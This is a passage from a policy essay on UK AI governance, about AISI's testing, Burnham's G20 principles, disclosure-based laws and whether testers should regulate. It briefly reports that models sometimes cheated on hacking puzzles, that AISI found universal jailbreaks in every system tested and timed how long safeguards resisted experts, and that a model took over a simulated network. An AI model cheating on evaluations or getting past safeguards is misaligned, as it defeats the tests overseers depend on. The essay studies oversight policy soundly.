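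It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to these principles. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. He told the committee that he had taken considerable advice beforehand, and had already decided in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The letter probably supported an announcement that was largely ready. But Burnham had been talking to AISI in the preceding days, so the institute could have influenced him before it put anything in writing.

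AISI's best-known tests measure how well a model attacks a network, whereas the passages Burnham quoted in the letter concern how fast AI is speeding up its own development. On this question, the government depends heavily on what the companies choose to tell it. METR's estimate for Anthropic, published earlier that month, relied on the company's own data. At the hearing, Byrne raised Anthropic's redactions to METR's report and asked Burnham whether developers would accept his principles. Burnham replied that his proposals came partly from conversations with developers, and that even people in the labs were becoming worried.

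Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and that a recent attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The government suspected that AI tools had enabled that attack but was still investigating. It promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services such as energy and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The amendment would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill should also cover its own services.

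The AI Security Institute (AISI) has begun to help write standards, although its founding paper ruled out any role in setting regulation. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which AISI published in October 2026, draws on three years of testing and research to propose practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI stresses that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Burnham's office has since announced that the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. AISI still has no power to impose rules, but others may base rules on its proposals.

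LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed another voluntary text that week, the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs policy conferences, drafted the ten principles, which came out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland.

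### What the measures cite

The table lists ten measures in date order. It includes recommendations and voluntary commitments as well as law, because little of the activity since 2025 has produced binding rules. "Unclear" means officials have not publicly tied the measure to a particular finding.

| Measure | Kind of evidence cited | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Expert opinion | Signatories write a safety framework, report on each model to the AI Office and report serious incidents |
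| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Expert opinion | Large developers publish a safety framework and model reports, and report critical incidents |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Unclear | Agencies measure hacking ability in a classified process; developers may submit models for review |
| White House testing framework, August 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Unclear | Companies form safety teams and hire auditors; voluntary |
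| AISI's proposed best practice, October 2026 | Government tests and research, in general | Nothing; developers may adopt it |
| Commons committee's recommendations, November 2026 | Incidents and expert opinion | Nothing yet; would add powers over access, release and incident reporting |
| Burnham's four principles, November 2026 | Expert opinion from AISI, talks with firms, cyberattacks | Nothing yet; a basis for talks in the G20 |
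| Planned amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, November 2026 | The attack on DWP | The government reviews whether the bill should cover its own services |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Unclear | Signatories follow ten principles; voluntary |

AISI's best-practice paper is the only measure in the table that openly builds on government testing, and it is not binding. The table probably understates the influence of tests. The classified American process may rely heavily on test results, and AISI's directors presumably had their own findings in mind when they wrote to Burnham. Politicians may also cite an incident because it is easier to explain than a test, even when the test persuaded them first.

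Still, incidents have drawn a much stronger political response than test findings. AISI reported in July that five models sometimes cheated on hacking puzzles, but the finding does not appear in any public measure. The attack on Hugging Face the same month prompted letters from a committee chair and demands from members of Congress, and it formed part of the Commons committee's case. An incident has a victim and a date, and reporters call the minister's office about it. Readers of a test result may reasonably decide to wait for more evidence, because the result comes with caveats about disabled filters and simulated networks.

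### Duties to disclose instead of technical limits

If a regulator knows too little to set a technical limit, it can require firms to disclose what they know. Most of the measures in the table take this approach. SB 53 and the EU code require frameworks and reports, the White House accord calls for auditors, and Burnham wants openness and independent checks. None of the published measures sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of hours that a safeguard must resist an expert.

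AISI has data that someone could use to draft such a figure, including how long its testers took to get past different models' biological safeguards. A legislator could, for example, require every new model to withstand five hours of expert attack. But a model could pass that test and fail it a week later because someone had posted a new jailbreak online, and two teams of experts might take very different times to break the same model. A duty to disclose would still avoid these problems even if the regulator knew as much as the developer.

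Some evidence also counts against the information gap being the main cause. The MHRA saw and published detailed results from TORTUS, yet proposed no maximum rate for unsupported passages in medical notes. It struggled to decide what should count as a fault and where paperwork becomes clinical advice, and better information does not settle those questions.

California's move toward disclosure also has a simpler, political explanation. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a shutdown mechanism and submit to yearly audits, and much of the industry opposed it. SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure, became law. Newsom's objection about evidence may have been sincere, but a disclosure law was also easier to pass. The information gap and the politics probably reinforced each other, because officials have difficulty overruling a company's technical objections without their own evidence.

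### Standards that resemble company policies

Several developers wrote safety policies before any law required them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each policy lists dangerous capabilities to watch for and ties stronger precautions to them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. The EU code and SB 53 then made a written framework the central duty and left developers to define its thresholds.

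The order of events suggests that firms influenced the rules. The Carnegie review's explanation is that SB 53 leaves developers to design their own risk management because they have much of the relevant expertise. This is the clearest link in any of these measures between an information gap and the content of a rule, though it comes from a review of the law rather than from the legislators who voted for it.

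But governments helped create the company policies. Before the 2023 summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and suggested what they should cover. Outside researchers, including some at METR, also promoted such policies. Some of the resemblance therefore reflects ideas that officials, researchers and companies developed together. It may also be sensible to start with a practice that engineers already know how to carry out.

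Rules modelled on firms' own policies can leave out the same risks. Developers' policies deal mostly with catastrophic risks, and so does SB 53. The EU code goes somewhat further by always requiring signatories to consider harmful manipulation. A rule modelled on a policy about biological weapons does little to address a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager. A firm can also choose a threshold that it knows its next model will not reach, and an outsider without test data would struggle to challenge that choice.

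A government tester such as AISI could correct this by checking the thresholds against its own results. For example, if a developer calls a model low-risk for hacking and AISI finds that the model can take over a defended network, the regulator has grounds to ask for a new threshold. This works only if AISI's results reach the regulator. Drafting best practice with developers gives AISI access to their knowledge, but the final text may then omit things the developers don't want to do.

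### Waiting for evidence

Legislators may also delay a rule because they do not know enough. SB 1047 is the best example. Newsom vetoed it and asked for empirical analysis, and SB 53 followed a year later. In the meantime, he received an expert report that did more to clarify how to gather evidence than to measure the risk. The Carnegie review implies that waiting for complete evidence is a mistake, because the technology changes faster than the evidence accumulates.

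A lack of evidence does less to explain why Britain has not made testing compulsory. By spring 2026 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and had watched a model take over a simulated company network. Ministers kept arguing for flexibility and regulation at the point of use. They cited AISI's evidence-gathering as a reason for confidence in the voluntary system, so more testing could reduce the pressure for a law.

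Relations with Washington probably mattered more. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a planned AI bill partly to align with the new Trump administration. The Commons committee notes that most firms building the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. AISI also gives Britain influence it might lose by antagonising American developers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with both countries while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

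Economic policy tended to have the same effect. The human rights committee observed that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, although it had also taken steps on national security. The political mood then changed. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as a public issue since he took office in July, The Straits Times reported. By December, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) was treating it as a matter of political competition. Evidence from tests had been building for two years before that, so public attention better explains the timing of Burnham's announcement.

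One way to separate these explanations is to look at measures that carry little political risk for a government. If ministers have good test results and still do not ask developers for a simple list of the tests they ran, lack of evidence can hardly be the reason. Their refusal would suggest that they fear losing developers' cooperation or annoying Washington.

### Whether the testers should regulate

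People debating AISI's future often confuse two proposals. One would give the institute a legal right to test models, and the other would let it decide, based on those tests, whether a developer may release them.

The case for a legal right of access is strong on the record so far. AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and as Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue, this arrangement is under threat. MPs heard of developers withholding models as early as 2024, and two developers held models back for 17 days in September 2026 at the White House's request. A cooperative developer could stop as soon as a result threatens an important launch, which is when the government most needs the test. A legal right would also treat companies alike, whereas now a developer that shares its models risks embarrassing findings that a less open competitor avoids.

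Opponents can reply that a law would secure only part of what AISI values. Parliament can make a company hand over a model, but it is much harder to make the company's engineers explain which results puzzled them. A developer compelled to share may send only the minimum, through a lawyer, as late as the law allows. American companies could also release their models later in Britain, or find that the US government forbids them to comply. How serious these problems are depends on how willingly companies would still cooperate under such a law, and no country has tried one for long enough to tell.

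Giving AISI the power to block a release is a bigger step. Supporters can point out that knowledge gets lost between tester and regulator, and that a single body would avoid this because the people who understood a result would also decide what to do about it. In the model by Carpenter and colleagues, a firm provides more information when it needs a regulator's approval. The EU's AI Office already combines evaluation with enforcement, though it does not approve models before release.

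One argument for separating advice from regulation is that a developer may show an adviser a half-understood fault that it would hide from an inspector who can fine it. Another is that a body that approves a model has a reason to defend the approval later, and might be slow to publish a finding that it had missed something. Norway's data protection authority supervised projects in its sandbox and sometimes sought changes to the law it enforced, which shows how roles can blur even without bad faith. Combining the roles could also affect staffing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people despite paying less than private companies. Some of them might not want to spend their time on licences and appeals, though others might find the work more attractive if it had legal force.

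The Commons committee lists powers over model access and powers to halt deployment as separate gaps. It describes AISI as "not a regulator" and wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. This position is compatible with a tester that can demand a model while someone else decides whether to release it.

Aviation has long worked in roughly this way. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand records and inspect wreckage, but it cannot ground an airline. Its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. It makes safety recommendations, often to the Civil Aviation Authority, which has regulatory powers. Whoever receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days and explain any decision not to act. The comparison is imperfect because investigators usually arrive after a crash, whereas AISI tests before release, when a developer has more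 to lose from delay. But a duty to reply could be useful whatever powers AISI gets. If the institute had to send each serious finding to a named regulator, and the regulator had to answer within 90 days, there would be a record of any finding that officials failed to follow up.
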